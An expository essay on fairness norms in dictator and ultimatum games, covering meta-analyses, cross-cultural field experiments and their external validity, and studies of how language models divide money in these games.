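People agree less in the dictator game. Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011) pooled 616 experimental treatments and found that dictators gave about 28% of the money on average. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six gave half, and about one in twenty gave everything. The average therefore combines at least two common ideas of what to do with a windfall, keeping it all and sharing it equally.

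Engel also found that dictators gave less in more developed countries. A 2017 meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, tested whether the difference between ultimatum and dictator offers depends on a country's level of development. It combined 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results, from about 30 countries for each game. To keep the games comparable, it left out experiments with hypothetical money, very small stakes, fewer than eight possible offers or players who had earned their role.

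The simple average offer was 41.5% in the ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. Less precise experiments tended to report lower offers, which can happen when journals prefer certain results. Correcting for this raised the averages to 42.6% and 30.6%.

The researchers then estimated what players would offer in the least and most developed countries in their data. They used three measures of development: an index built from income, human development and poverty; the share of adults with a bank account; and a World Bank ranking of how easy it is to do business.

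| Measure of development | Dictator offer, least developed | Dictator offer, most developed | Ultimatum offer, least developed | Ultimatum offer, most developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, human development and poverty | 36% | 21% | 42% | 38% |
| Bank accounts | 39% | 24% | 42% | 39% |
| Ease of doing business | 38% | 23% | 40% | 40% |

Ultimatum offers hardly change with development, but dictator offers fall by about 15 points. The gap between the games is therefore 3 to 6 points in the least developed countries and 15 to 18 in the most developed. Judged by the ultimatum game alone, people in rich countries would seem about as generous as anyone else.

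*Social preferences across different populations* concludes that people in less developed countries tend to be fair and people in more developed countries unfair. This depends on an unusual definition of fairness, in which a dictator is fair if she gives at least as much as proposers offer in the ultimatum game. The paper uses ultimatum offers as the benchmark because they supposedly equal the average minimum that responders will accept, which it treats as the local norm.

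The argument fails when responders differ. Suppose half of them accept any offer of at least 20 out of 100 and the other half accept only 40 or more, so the average minimum is 30. If the proposer offers that average, half the responders refuse and she earns 35 on average. She would earn an average of 40 by offering 20, and 60 by offering 40. The Yasawan villagers, who thought half was the proper share but would accept offers close to zero, also show that a minimum acceptable offer can be far below the norm.

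The gap in offers is probably smaller in poor countries, but the researchers' failure to find a significant difference there doesn't show that it is zero. On the first measure, the estimated gap was still 6 points.

These results seem to conflict with the second round of field experiments, in which people who bought more of their food gave more. But the meta-analysis gives every experiment in a country the same development score, while the field researchers measured each community's own involvement in markets. Generosity could rise as a village of gardeners starts to trade and still be lower among students in a rich country. Much of the conflict may come from the difference between students and other adults.

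### Students and other adults

About three-quarters of the results in the 2017 analysis came from laboratories, and all but one of the laboratory studies used students. Experiments outside laboratories were more often in poorer countries. Richer countries could therefore look less generous partly because researchers there tested students.

When the researchers controlled for this, laboratory dictators gave about 6 points less than dictators elsewhere, while laboratory ultimatum proposers offered about 3 points more. The estimated effect of the first development index on dictator offers fell by nearly half but remained significant. So students seem to explain only part of the decline in giving. The comparison can't separate the effect of being a student from that of playing in a laboratory, because the two almost always occur together.

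The American field data also point to a larger difference in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. Emory students gave 15 points less than adults in rural Missouri as dictators but only 7 points less in the ultimatum game, though few Missourians played the dictator game. The gap may be smaller in the ultimatum game because students fear refusal and so offer more than they would give freely.

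Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant difference in offers or refusals between subject pools made up mainly of economics or business students and other pools, even though economics students learn the theory that predicts selfish play. The 2017 analysis found that economics students gave 4 to 6 points less as dictators, but only after controlling for whether the experiment took place in a laboratory. These differences are smaller than the gap between Emory and Missouri.

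### Asking the general population

National surveys avoid relying on students. For the Global Preferences Survey, interviewers asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how much of an unexpected sum they would give to a good cause, and how willing they were to punish unfair treatment at a cost to themselves (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*). Answers differed between countries, but they differed much more between people in the same country, as in the field experiments.

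These questions resemble the two games only loosely. The money was hypothetical, and the recipient was a good cause rather than an anonymous equal. Someone might give generously to a hospital but see no reason to give anything to another player who drew the worse role. The survey is therefore better evidence about generosity and willingness to punish than about how people think a sum should be divided.

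Spectator experiments measure views about fair division more directly than ultimatum and dictator games do. A spectator splits real money between two other people and gains nothing from the choice. This removes both self-interest and fear of refusal. Researchers can also vary how one person came to have more than the other, which the standard games do not do.

In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden compared spectators from the general populations of the United States and Norway. Two workers had done the same task, and one of them was due to receive all the money. In one version a lottery had picked that worker, and in another the worker had been more productive. Spectators could leave the division as it was or move money to the other worker.

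Americans and Norwegians both accepted more inequality when it came from productivity than when it came from luck, but Americans accepted more in both cases. In a further version, moving money reduced the total, and the two groups cared about this loss to a similar degree. The difference between them was therefore mainly about fairness.

Almås and colleagues distinguish three views of fairness. Egalitarians split the money equally whatever the reason for the difference. Meritocrats even out differences due to luck but let the more productive worker keep more. Libertarians accept both kinds of inequality. All three views had many supporters in both Norway and the United States, so neither country has a single shared norm, but egalitarians were more common in Norway and libertarians were more common in the United States.

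*Fairness Across the World*, by the same researchers and Erik Sørensen, extended the design to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Spectators cared much more about whether inequality came from luck or merit than about whether redistribution was costly. The distinction between luck and merit is therefore widespread, but countries differed a good deal in how much inequality people accepted.

Entitlement changes behaviour in the ultimatum game too, as it did when Güth and Tietz auctioned the roles. The 2017 meta-analysis excluded experiments with earned roles because players may feel they deserve to keep more.

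People in industrialised countries agree most in the ultimatum game, when two anonymous players divide a windfall and one can refuse the other's offer. Mean offers are usually between 40% and 45%, and many people offer half. This agreement is closer to a shared convention about one kind of bargain than to a shared norm of fairness. Many people give much less when the other player can't refuse, and people who would divide a windfall the same way may disagree about how to divide earnings. An egalitarian and a meritocrat would both split a lottery prize equally between two strangers, so a game played with unearned money doesn't show which view a player holds.

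## Do anonymous cash games measure everyday fairness?

Unlike the stake in an experiment, what people share in ordinary life is usually something they worked for, and it is more often food or labour than cash. They also know who is getting it and will meet that person again. These differences matter because researchers use average offers to describe how fair a society is. The games have external validity, meaning that their results hold outside the experiment, if people or societies that offer more also share more in ordinary life.

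### Play that resembles custom

Henrich and colleagues found several societies in which people played the games much as they behave in everyday life. The clearest case is a public goods game among the Orma of Kenya. Groups of four could pay money into a common fund, which Ensminger doubled and shared equally. When she described the game to her assistants, they immediately identified it as *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money from every household for a project such as a road or a school. The players also called it "the harambee game". They paid in 58% of their money on average, and a quarter of them paid in everything.

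In Lamalera, 63% of ultimatum proposers offered half, and most of the rest offered more. Whaling crews there have fixed rules for dividing a catch. One person cuts the whale into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others, including some who had no part in the hunt. The stake in the game was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have reminded players of dividing a whale.

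Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. They take no share of it, and the other households divide it equally. Aché proposers may have thought of the stake as meat that a family member had brought home, which would explain why nearly all of them offered 40% or more.

The Hadza also share meat widely, but with much complaining. Some hunters wait at the edge of camp until dark so they can sneak meat into their huts. Those who share do so largely because they fear gossip and exclusion. Hadza proposers similarly tried to keep most of the money, and responders often punished them for it.

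These parallels are suggestive, but they are easy to find once the results are known. Ensminger's assistants named the harambee as soon as they heard the rules, but Henrich and colleagues seem to have drawn most of the other comparisons after learning how people had played. If the Hadza had offered half, their wide sharing of meat would have seemed just as good an explanation. Similarly, Henrich and colleagues say that low ultimatum offers among the Tsimane of Bolivia are unsurprising because families cooperate little with outsiders. But 134 Tsimane also played a public goods game, and they contributed 54% on average, about as much as students do. Only 5% contributed nothing.

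Even where play does parallel daily life, there are two possible explanations. Growing up in Lamalera may make a person more fair-minded in general, which would show in any game. Or the game may remind players of a particular custom, whose rules they then follow. For the Orma at least, the results favour the second explanation. Richer households are expected to give more in a real harambee, and richer men did give more in the public goods game. If they were simply more generous in general, they should also have made higher ultimatum offers. But wealth did not predict offers in the ultimatum game, which no one had compared to a harambee. This evidence is thin, since only 24 people played the public goods game.

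Players who follow a custom may also bring expectations that the game does not justify. Ensminger pointed out that people who shirk a real harambee face strict enforcement, while nobody could punish a free rider in her experiment. Her players may have contributed because they trusted the institution of harambee, even though it did not operate in the game.

### The same people outside the game

A stricter test compares individuals' choices in the games with their behavior at home. *Collective Action in Action* (Gurven and Winking, 2008) makes this comparison in Cosincho, the Tsimane village of about 215 people where the second-round games took place. From July 2002 to June 2003, observers spent three hours at a time with families there. Every half hour they noted what each person was doing, who was with them, and who had produced the food they were eating.

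The researchers also recorded work on a village well. People in Cosincho complained that the river water made them ill, but they had long ago abandoned a half-dug well. In November 2002 the team bought concrete to finish it, and the chief went from house to house asking all 41 eligible men to help. This was a real public goods problem, because a man who stayed at home could still use the water. Nineteen men worked at least once over nine working days, supplying 18% of the labour the village could have provided.

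The table shows whether people who did more of each thing made higher or lower offers:

| Everyday behaviour | People compared | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days worked on the well | 18 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Share of food given outside the immediate family | 14 | No clear link | Higher |
| Time spent visiting other families | 34–35 | No clear link | No clear link |
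| Number of companions from outside the family | 34–35 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Serving home-brewed beer to visitors | 34–35 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Drinking other people's beer | 34–35 | Lower | No clear link |

Neither link remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and none of the six behaviours predicted a responder's minimum acceptable offer.

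The result was the same in Fátima, a larger village where people had played the third-party punishment game. A week after the game, a visiting priest announced a communal feast and urged everyone to bring food. Members of 10 of the 85 households contributed food or help, and adults from 34 households ate. Those who contributed had offered no more in the game than those who did not.

With so few people, any one of these comparisons could easily miss a real link, so Gurven and Winking calculated how many of their 20 tests should detect links of different strengths. At their lenient threshold, they would expect about 19 tests to find a link if the true correlation between game and daily behaviour was 0.6, 13 if it was 0.4, and five if it was 0.2. Two tests found a link, which is the number expected by chance at that threshold. This is fairly convincing evidence against a strong link, but weaker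 evidence against a correlation of 0.2, because many tests used the same people's offers and so would tend to succeed or fail together.

The everyday behaviours were hardly related to one another either. Of the 15 possible pairs, only one had a significant correlation: men who worked more on the well also tended to serve more beer (0.45). The games may therefore have failed to measure general generosity partly because Tsimane who were generous in one way were not especially likely to be generous in others. Gurven and Winking argue that people's circumstances and what they must give up to help matter more than their character. For example, none of the 14 men who lived near the main river worked on the well, because it was at least 20 minutes' walk from their homes.

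The two other studies they know of point in a similar direction. Among the Aché, people who shared more food did not offer more in the ultimatum game or contribute more to a common fund, even when others could see what they gave. This weakens the comparison between Aché offers and Aché meat sharing, at least for individuals. The other study found that people who gave more in an experiment also gave more to charity, but the link was weak.

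Everyday generosity is hard to measure too. Gurven and Winking report that about half of 570 Tsimane adults said relatives or neighbours had helped them through a misfortune. In a paper from the same year, Gurven and colleagues cite a figure of 5% of households in two villages. The researchers may have asked different questions, but the gap makes it unclear which account of Tsimane life a game should match.

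### Stingy players, generous neighbours

The Tsimane seem, if anything, more generous in some games than in daily life. They put more than half their money into a common fund but supplied less than a fifth of the possible labour for the well, although different villagers took part in each. Polly Wiessner found the opposite among the Ju/'hoansi, a people of the Kalahari in southern Africa. She ran the dictator and ultimatum games and then tracked what players did with their winnings. According to the abstract of her 2009 article, quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?*, the players were stingy and did not punish each other in the games, but were generous and did punish in everyday life.

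The website Peaceful Societies summarises Wiessner's account of a feast where people loudly criticised behaviour they thought improper, as is traditional. Everyone knew how a goat's meat should be divided. Wiessner concludes that the Ju/'hoansi follow their sharing rules in the village, where they can watch one another, but may be as selfish as they like when nobody can know who did what.

In her study, the Ju/'hoansi apparently could tell the game from ordinary life, so habits of sharing do not carry over into the game everywhere. This counts against the view that people can't help treating an anonymous game as ordinary life. Burnham and Kurzban, in their commentary on Henrich and colleagues, compare players to herring gulls, which choose eggs well in nature but badly when researchers add artificial ones.

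Anonymity may therefore distort comparisons between societies. If people in one society share because they have learned to value sharing, and people in another share because their neighbours are watching, anonymity will lower offers only in the second. Low offers could then mean that a society relies more on public pressure, even if its people share just as much food as others do.

### What happens when players know the name

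In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of anonymity directly. They ran the ultimatum game in 2010 in 35 small communities near a rainforest reserve in eastern Sierra Leone. The villages had about 220 people on average, who relied on each other and on local chiefs for land, labour and settling disputes. The researchers randomly paired 632 heads of household and gave each proposer 5,000 leones, about a day's wage.

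They also randomly assigned each pair to one of four versions of the game. In one, neither player learned the other's name. In the others, the proposer learned the responder's name, knew that the responder would learn the proposer's name, or both. In earlier studies, givers chose their own partners, and people who choose a friend would probably give more anyway. Pairing people at random avoids this problem.

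The average offers were as follows, as percentages of the stake:

| Names revealed | Proposers | Mean offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 129 | 36% | 1 |
| Responder's, to the proposer | 60 | 40% | 0 |
| Proposer's, to the responder | 63 | 34% | 2 |
| Both | 62 | 38% | 5 |

Proposers who knew the responder's name offered about 4 points more than those in the anonymous game. The difference was about 5 points, or 15% of the anonymous offer, after controlling for the village and the proposer's characteristics. Revealing the proposer's name made no difference. If proposers had been worried about their reputation, we would expect offers to rise when their own name was revealed, not the responder's, because only a responder who knows the proposer's name can hold a low offer against him. Proposers seem to have cared more about a particular neighbour than about an unnamed one.

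The version in which both players knew each other's names is closest to everyday life, but its result is the least clear. Offers were about 2 points higher than in the anonymous game, or 3 points after the same controls, and this could easily be due to chance. Offers also varied more, with both the largest share at 40% or less and the only ones above 60%, including one of the whole stake. People in a village have different obligations to different neighbours, and half of the players came from families that could stand for the chieftaincy, so a proposer might offer a patron and a poor migrant very different amounts. If so, the average offer does not describe a single norm.

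Responders refused only eight offers, five of them when both names were known. That is too few to say whether people are more willing to refuse someone they know.

Sircar and colleagues conclude that anonymous games underestimate what people consider a fair offer to someone they know. The effect they found in Sierra Leone is only about a quarter of the 22-point gap between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students, so anonymity would have to matter far more among the Machiguenga to explain that gap. It might, since in one public goods experiment that Henrich and colleagues cite, reducing anonymity made Chinese students much more cooperative but had no effect on Canadians. Testing this would require running anonymous and non-anonymous games in each society being compared.

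### What the game reminds people of

The name of a game can affect how people play, as can the name of the partner. Henrich and colleagues describe experiments in which students contributed less to a public goods game when it was presented as a joint investment, or "Wall Street game", than when it was presented as a contribution to a social event, or "community game", although the payoffs were identical.

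Researchers usually try to avoid such effects by describing the game in neutral terms. But this leaves players free to compare it to something familiar, as the Orma did, and people in different societies may choose different comparisons. The dictator game is probably more open to this than the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues call it a "weak situation" because only the dictator's own idea of what is proper constrains her, and small cues can change that idea. An ultimatum proposer must also consider that the responder may refuse the offer, whatever the game reminds her of.

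A researcher can also do the reverse and frame the game as a division that people already know. Minhua Yan lived for 14 months in Dizhengdang, a village of the Derung people in south-western China. When two households there farm a plot together, they traditionally split the crop equally between them, even if one has sent more workers. In Derung villages downstream, households divide the crop according to how many workers each one sent.

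Between 2002 and 2005 a government programme turned about 97% of the local farmland back into forest, and a road reached the village in 2006. Land and labour are now worth more, so a household that contributes more of either gives up more when it follows the household rule and divides equally.

In *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow*, Yan and colleagues studied why villagers still followed the rule of dividing joint harvests equally among households. Villagers described 31 joint harvests they had divided, and in 20 of them each household got the same share. The true proportion is probably higher, because the researchers had looked especially for exceptions.

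They then ran an ultimatum game about a shared harvest of 50 *jin* (25 kg) of rice. In one version, both households had supplied two workers, and 88% of proposers offered half. In the other, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's only one. Dividing the rice in proportion to labour would have given the responder about 17 *jin*, but 12 of the 21 proposers offered 25.

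Most players didn't think this was the best division. Afterwards, 52 of 72 said the best division in the unequal version was by labour, and only 13 chose equal shares for each household. Fifty-one correctly guessed that the majority would prefer division by labour. Of the 13 proposers who had offered half or more, only four thought half was best.

Fear of refusal seems a poor explanation, because proposers had little to fear. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept, and 19 of the 20 would have taken 17 *jin*, the same number as would have taken 25. A proposer who offered 17 would have kept 31 *jin* on average, compared with 24 for one who offered 25. The one responder who refused 17 had only recently started making their household's farming decisions.

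Eight proposers offered half even though they preferred division by labour and expected most of their neighbours to prefer it too. All eight said they were following tradition, and one explained, "we do what we have always been doing." Similarly, in 15 of the 20 harvests that villagers had divided equally, nobody had discussed how to divide them.

Yan and colleagues conclude that people keep to the norm because they want to follow tradition, not because they fear disapproval. The evidence against fear of disapproval is good for the anonymous game but less clear for daily life. The researchers asked 24 people who had contributed more to a joint plot what would happen if they proposed a larger share for themselves. Eleven expected their partner to accept without being upset, and four expected trouble. But seven said they would never propose it and wouldn't guess at the reaction, which might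 be a sign of how awkward the request would be. The researchers also didn't ask proposers how likely they thought a refusal was. And people seem to have guessed their neighbours' opinions mostly by assuming that others agreed with them, so they may not have felt sure enough of their guesses to break with custom.

Half was the most common division both in Yan and colleagues' game and in the fields, so the game predicted village practice well. This is better evidence of external validity than most of the first-round parallels, because the researchers documented the custom in detail instead of inferring it from the offers. However, the same result shows that it is risky to infer a fairness preference from an offer alone. Yasawan villagers in Fiji and many Derung proposers both offered half, but the Yasawans said half was proper, while those Derung proposers thought another division was better.

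### Understanding, scrutiny and the size of the stake

Some differences between societies could come from how well people understood the games. Field researchers usually tested players and excluded those who failed, and understanding was mostly unrelated to offers. Henrich ranked Mapuche players on how well they grasped the strategy and handled the sums, and neither ranking predicted their offers. Marlowe counted how many practice examples each Hadza player needed. The number was unrelated to men's offers, but women who needed fewer examples offered more. Women in larger camps also offered more, so camp size may explain the link.

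The tests show that players could work out who would get what, but not that they believed what the researcher had told them, for example that nobody would learn their choices. In Cosincho, the dictator game took up most of the first day. Only 13 people had played the ultimatum game by sunset, and the other 54 played the next day. The researchers had forbidden people to talk about the games while waiting, but they could hardly enforce this overnight.

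Players also knew that a researcher was recording their choices, which rarely happens when people share in everyday life. The secret dictator game among the Orma and the Samburu suggests that being observed matters little for some herders. In the nine Tsimane villages, announcing names and offers to everyone raised the average dictator offer by only 4 points. But players in the secret version still knew they were in an experiment, so these results don't show how much people would give a stranger if they found money and no one had asked them to divide it.

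Even in an anonymous game, players still observe their own choices. George Ainslie, in another commentary on the first round, argues that people treat their choices as evidence of what sort of person they are. He ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which he told players to win as much as they could. Some cooperated when it cost them money and explained, "I'm just the kind of person who does that." If he is right, a dictator who gives in private may be protecting her opinion of herself, which is also a reason people are fair in everyday life. The game would then be less artificial than it looks, but researchers would be unable to isolate the motive they want to study.

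The size of the stake seems to matter less. Henrich and colleagues report that multiplying it by up to 25 in student ultimatum games changed average offers by only one or two percentage points. The first-round results also do not suggest that larger stakes consistently raise or lower offers. Lamalera, where the stake was largest, had the highest mean offer of the round, while two groups of Mongolian herders with nearly as much to divide offered about 35%. The form of the stake and how people got it may matter more. Gurven and Winking point out that cash is easier to hide than meat, and that people work for most of what they share, while the stake is a windfall. When students had to earn the money first, dictators gave very little.

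### Norms for strangers and money

One reply to these objections is that researchers should never have expected the games to measure general kindness. An anonymous cash game tests how people divide unearned money with someone they can't identify. A society could have strong rules about sharing meat but none about dividing such money, and a low offer would correctly show that it lacks the second kind. Gurven and Winking suggest that this is why people in market societies, who constantly deal with strangers and need rules of politeness for doing so, often offer more than people in small communities who share food every day but seldom meet a stranger.

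This reply explains how the Ju/'hoansi could be stingy in the games and generous to their neighbours, but it greatly narrows the claim about the games. It also fits the field experiments only loosely, since the unnamed partner was usually from the same community, not a stranger. Most villagers don't deal with unidentifiable neighbours in normal life. They may have treated the partner as a neighbour, a stranger or nobody in particular, and we can't tell which from the offers.

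Another reply is that the games may describe groups even if they fail to describe individuals. One player's offer depends on mood, confusion and recent events at home, but much of this variation averages out over 30 people. A society's mean offer could therefore reflect its norms even if individual offers don't predict what people do with their food. The statistical reasoning is sound, but the claim needs evidence from daily life. The strongest figure that Henrich and colleagues give is a correlation of 0.79, just short of significance, between mean ultimatum offers and mean public goods contributions in six societies. That shows some consistency between the two games but doesn't compare either with behaviour at home, and nobody in either round measured everyday sharing in the same way across all the societies.

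Gurven and Winking still want to use the games, because giving everyone the same task provides a degree of control that fieldworkers rarely have, and some situations are hard to observe in any other way. They recommend using the games alongside ethnography, with less anonymity, repeated play under varied conditions, and designs suited to a specific question.

### What a mean offer can show

The 26% result from Camisea shows that Machiguenga adults who had passed a test of the rules usually offered an unnamed villager a quarter or less of an unexpected sum. It is also fairly good evidence that they had no strong rule requiring an equal split of such money, because people who shared one would have made more offers near half. It doesn't show that a Machiguenga family is stingy with its fish or that its members would treat a named neighbour the same way.

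Small gaps between sites are weak evidence of different fairness norms. Revealing the responder's name changed offers in Sierra Leone by about 5 points, and the monopolist wording changed student offers by more than that, so two societies whose means differ by that much may have understood the situation differently. A 20-point gap under the same protocol is harder to dismiss, but Tsimane villages differed from one another by as much, so the mean may still describe one village rather than the whole society.

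We also can't tell from a mean offer whether people are following a belief about what is fair, a custom they would gladly change, or a guess about what others will refuse. To separate these, researchers have to ask people what they think is proper and what they expect their neighbours to think, find out which offers responders would accept, and watch how people divide things outside the game. Yan and colleagues did most of this, but only for one rule in one village.

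## Do language models have one default way of splitting money?

Researchers can run the same games on a language model by describing the rules in writing and asking for a number. The model earns nothing and usually has no real partner, so its answers are even harder to interpret than a villager's. But researchers can repeat a game a hundred times in an afternoon, which makes it easy to see whether the model has a default, meaning a division it usually gives when nobody has told it to answer as a particular person or member of a particular society.

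### Three versions of the claim

People who say that models inherit one common fairness convention could mean at least three different things.

The field experiments are evidence against the idea that models share a default split because they copy a convention common to all humans. Mean ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 57% across the first 15 societies studied, and most Gusii responders would have refused an ordinary Tsimane offer. Models may still be copying the people who wrote most of their training text, since students in rich countries do make similar ultimatum offers.

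They could also mean that models blend many people's writing into one default. Human variation is consistent with this version, which already assumes that people differ. If it is right, models from different developers should agree, as long as the developers train on similar text.

Or they could mean that developers impose a default later. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which produces a base model, then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers until it behaves like a helpful assistant. If raters prefer even-handed answers, the finished model may favour equal splits regardless of how the people in its training text behaved. Human variation doesn't rule out this version either. If it is right, a base model and the finished one should divide money differently.

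Researchers have made remarks close to each version of the shared-convention claim. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models, "like humans", show fairness concerns and refuse low offers, though how closely they match people varies with the model and the prompt. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, advise experimenters to treat models as "counterparts to representative individuals from the general human population", which is close to the idea of a blend. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that later training makes models behave more in ways people approve of and less in the ways people actually behave. None of these works defends a full version of the claim, so all three versions are inferences from such remarks.

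### Giving half when nobody can refuse

Experiments with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022, found that it tended towards fair splits in the dictator game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight later models, which were Mixtral 8x7B from 2023, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B from 2024, and DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 3 mini from 2025. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and put each one to every model ten times. They also varied the amount, the currency or other unit, and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's question.

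Most models' offers centred on an equal split, whatever the researchers varied. Human dictators give about 28% on average, so the models were more generous than people. When the models did not split equally, they tended to give more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, while Qwen was more likely than the others to keep it.

DeepSeek and Claude gave close to half in every setting, but Gemini and Grok were erratic. Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Short system prompts made little difference, but the long one from DeepSeek's own chatbot made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama markedly more generous. Einwiller and colleagues also list Llama among the models that hardly responded to system prompts, so their evidence on it is unclear.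 One weakness of the method is that each model converted its own written answers into numbers, with no independent check.

Models designed to reason at length before answering give less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran the dictator game 100 times on standard and reasoning versions from four developers. All the models came out between May 2024 and February 2025:

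| Developer | Standard model | Mean gift | Reasoning version | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 50% | o1 | 42% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 49% | R1 | 28% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 32% |

The standard models agree well across developers, differing by at most 9 points. The reasoning versions are all lower and a little further apart. Different training could explain the gap between the two columns, but Li and Shirado found a similar effect within a single model. In a public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered at once and in 33% when the researchers made it work through 15 steps first.

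The averages don't show how much each model's gifts varied from run to run. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of its 100 runs. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 runs. Its mean of 42 points and standard deviation of 18 are what we would see if it had given half in the other 84. DeepSeek's R1 gave 28% on average with a standard deviation of only 4 points, so most of its gifts were probably between 20% and 36%.

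R1's mean matches the human mean almost exactly, but its behaviour doesn't match people's. The human mean averages many people who keep everything with others who give half. None of these models reproduced that mixture, although o1 came closest by switching between the two most common human answers. So a model that has learned from many different people doesn't necessarily reproduce the variation among them.

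The equal splits are also evidence against the idea that models copy a shared human convention, at least if copying means doing what people do, because people usually give less than half when the other player can't refuse. But people often say that half is proper, as the Yasawan villagers did, and a model trained on text learns from what people write about fairness as well as from reports of what they do.

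A search found no dictator or ultimatum results for a model released in 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, from a repeated cooperation game played by Claude 4.6, released in 2026, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. All three cooperated much more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. But in the last round, when cooperating could bring no future reward, Claude 4.6 always cooperated with a generous partner and GPT-5.2 never did. Newer models may still differ in how they treat someone who can't respond, though choosing whether to cooperate is a different task from dividing a sum.

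### Offers and thresholds in the ultimatum game

Agreement between models is weaker in the ultimatum game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran it on 12 small models that anyone can download. These are their mean offers, with each model's size in billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

| Model | Developer and year | Mean ultimatum offer |
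|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba, 2025 | 49% |
| Qwen3 14B | Alibaba, 2025 | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba, 2025 | 22% |
| Qwen3 4B | Alibaba, 2025 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Alibaba, 2024 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alibaba, 2024 | 60% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | Alibaba, 2024 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google, 2024 | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | Microsoft, 2024 | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI, 2023 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta, 2024 | 47% |
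| R1-Distill 7B | DeepSeek, 2025 | 20% |

Seven of the 12 models offered between 47% and 51%, so half is the most common default here too. But offers ranged from 20% to 60%, slightly wider than the range across the 15 small-scale societies. Models from one developer differed almost as much as models from different ones. Alibaba's ranged from 22% to 60%, so similar training text and a single developer were not enough to produce one default.

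Offers in the field experiments varied mostly between people in the same society, whereas almost all the variation among five of Bin Tareaf's models was between one model and another. For each of those five, the averages of separate 50-game runs differed by less than a percentage point. These models are small and most are old, so the range may be narrower among the models that most people use.

Models usually accept lower offers than people do. Wang and colleagues tested 2024 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, collecting 100 answers to each question. All except DeepSeek V3 set a lower minimum acceptable offer than people did. GPT-4o's minimum was $1 out of $100 in every run, although it always gave $50 as a dictator.

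Among the human groups, the Yasawan villagers come closest to this combination, but GPT-4o did not necessarily learn it from people like them. Accepting $1 is the textbook answer for a player who cares only about money, and an equal split is the textbook example of fairness. GPT-4o may be giving a familiar answer to each question separately.

GPT-4o's threshold also depends on the experiment. Li and Shirado found a mean minimum of 10%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, while Wang and colleagues got 1% every time. The two teams used different instructions, and thresholds seem especially sensitive to them. When Wang and colleagues assigned the models identities such as an age, a sex or an occupation, about half of the answers to the responder's question changed significantly, but only an eighth of those in a public goods game did. Having the models choose from a list of 21 options instead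 of giving any number changed 11 of the 20 averages they compared.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each model's answers varied over five decisions, including those in the two games. They divided the standard deviation by the range of possible answers and averaged the results. A group of people scored 0.23, Llama 0.22 and Qwen 0.11, while the two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, scored only 0.05 and 0.03.

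GPT-4o nevertheless passed a test of resemblance to people in every game. The test draws one answer from the model and one from a person, then compares how common each answer is among people. A model that always gave the most common human answer could never lose this test, though no group of people plays so uniformly. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model is a representative individual. The four models also differed from one another in every game.

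### Remembering an answer or having a disposition

The ultimatum game is one of the most famous experiments in economics, so language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of it. A model that offers half may be repeating the known result. Before calling its choice a disposition, we would want to see it choose similarly when the wording changes and adjust sensibly when the payoffs change.

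Bin Tareaf tested the second condition with an altered game in which a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, and so should refuse any offer below 40. A model relying on memorized patterns of human play might still accept 35, because people normally accept a little over a third. Each model responded to nine offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times per offer, in both the original and altered games.

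Only R1-Distill, the one model of the 12 trained in step-by-step reasoning, put its threshold in the right place. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three never developed a threshold, including Qwen3 8B, which accepted 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Qwen3 32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which would be reasonable for a person in the ordinary game but loses points in this one.

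Qwen3 32B's result is the best evidence of a remembered answer, but the test is less informative about fairness. R1-Distill's choices in the altered game match those of a player maximizing money, so they show that it worked out the payoffs but not whether it favors fair splits. Bin Tareaf ran a version of R1 small enough for a home computer, and one model is too few to show that reasoning training made the difference.

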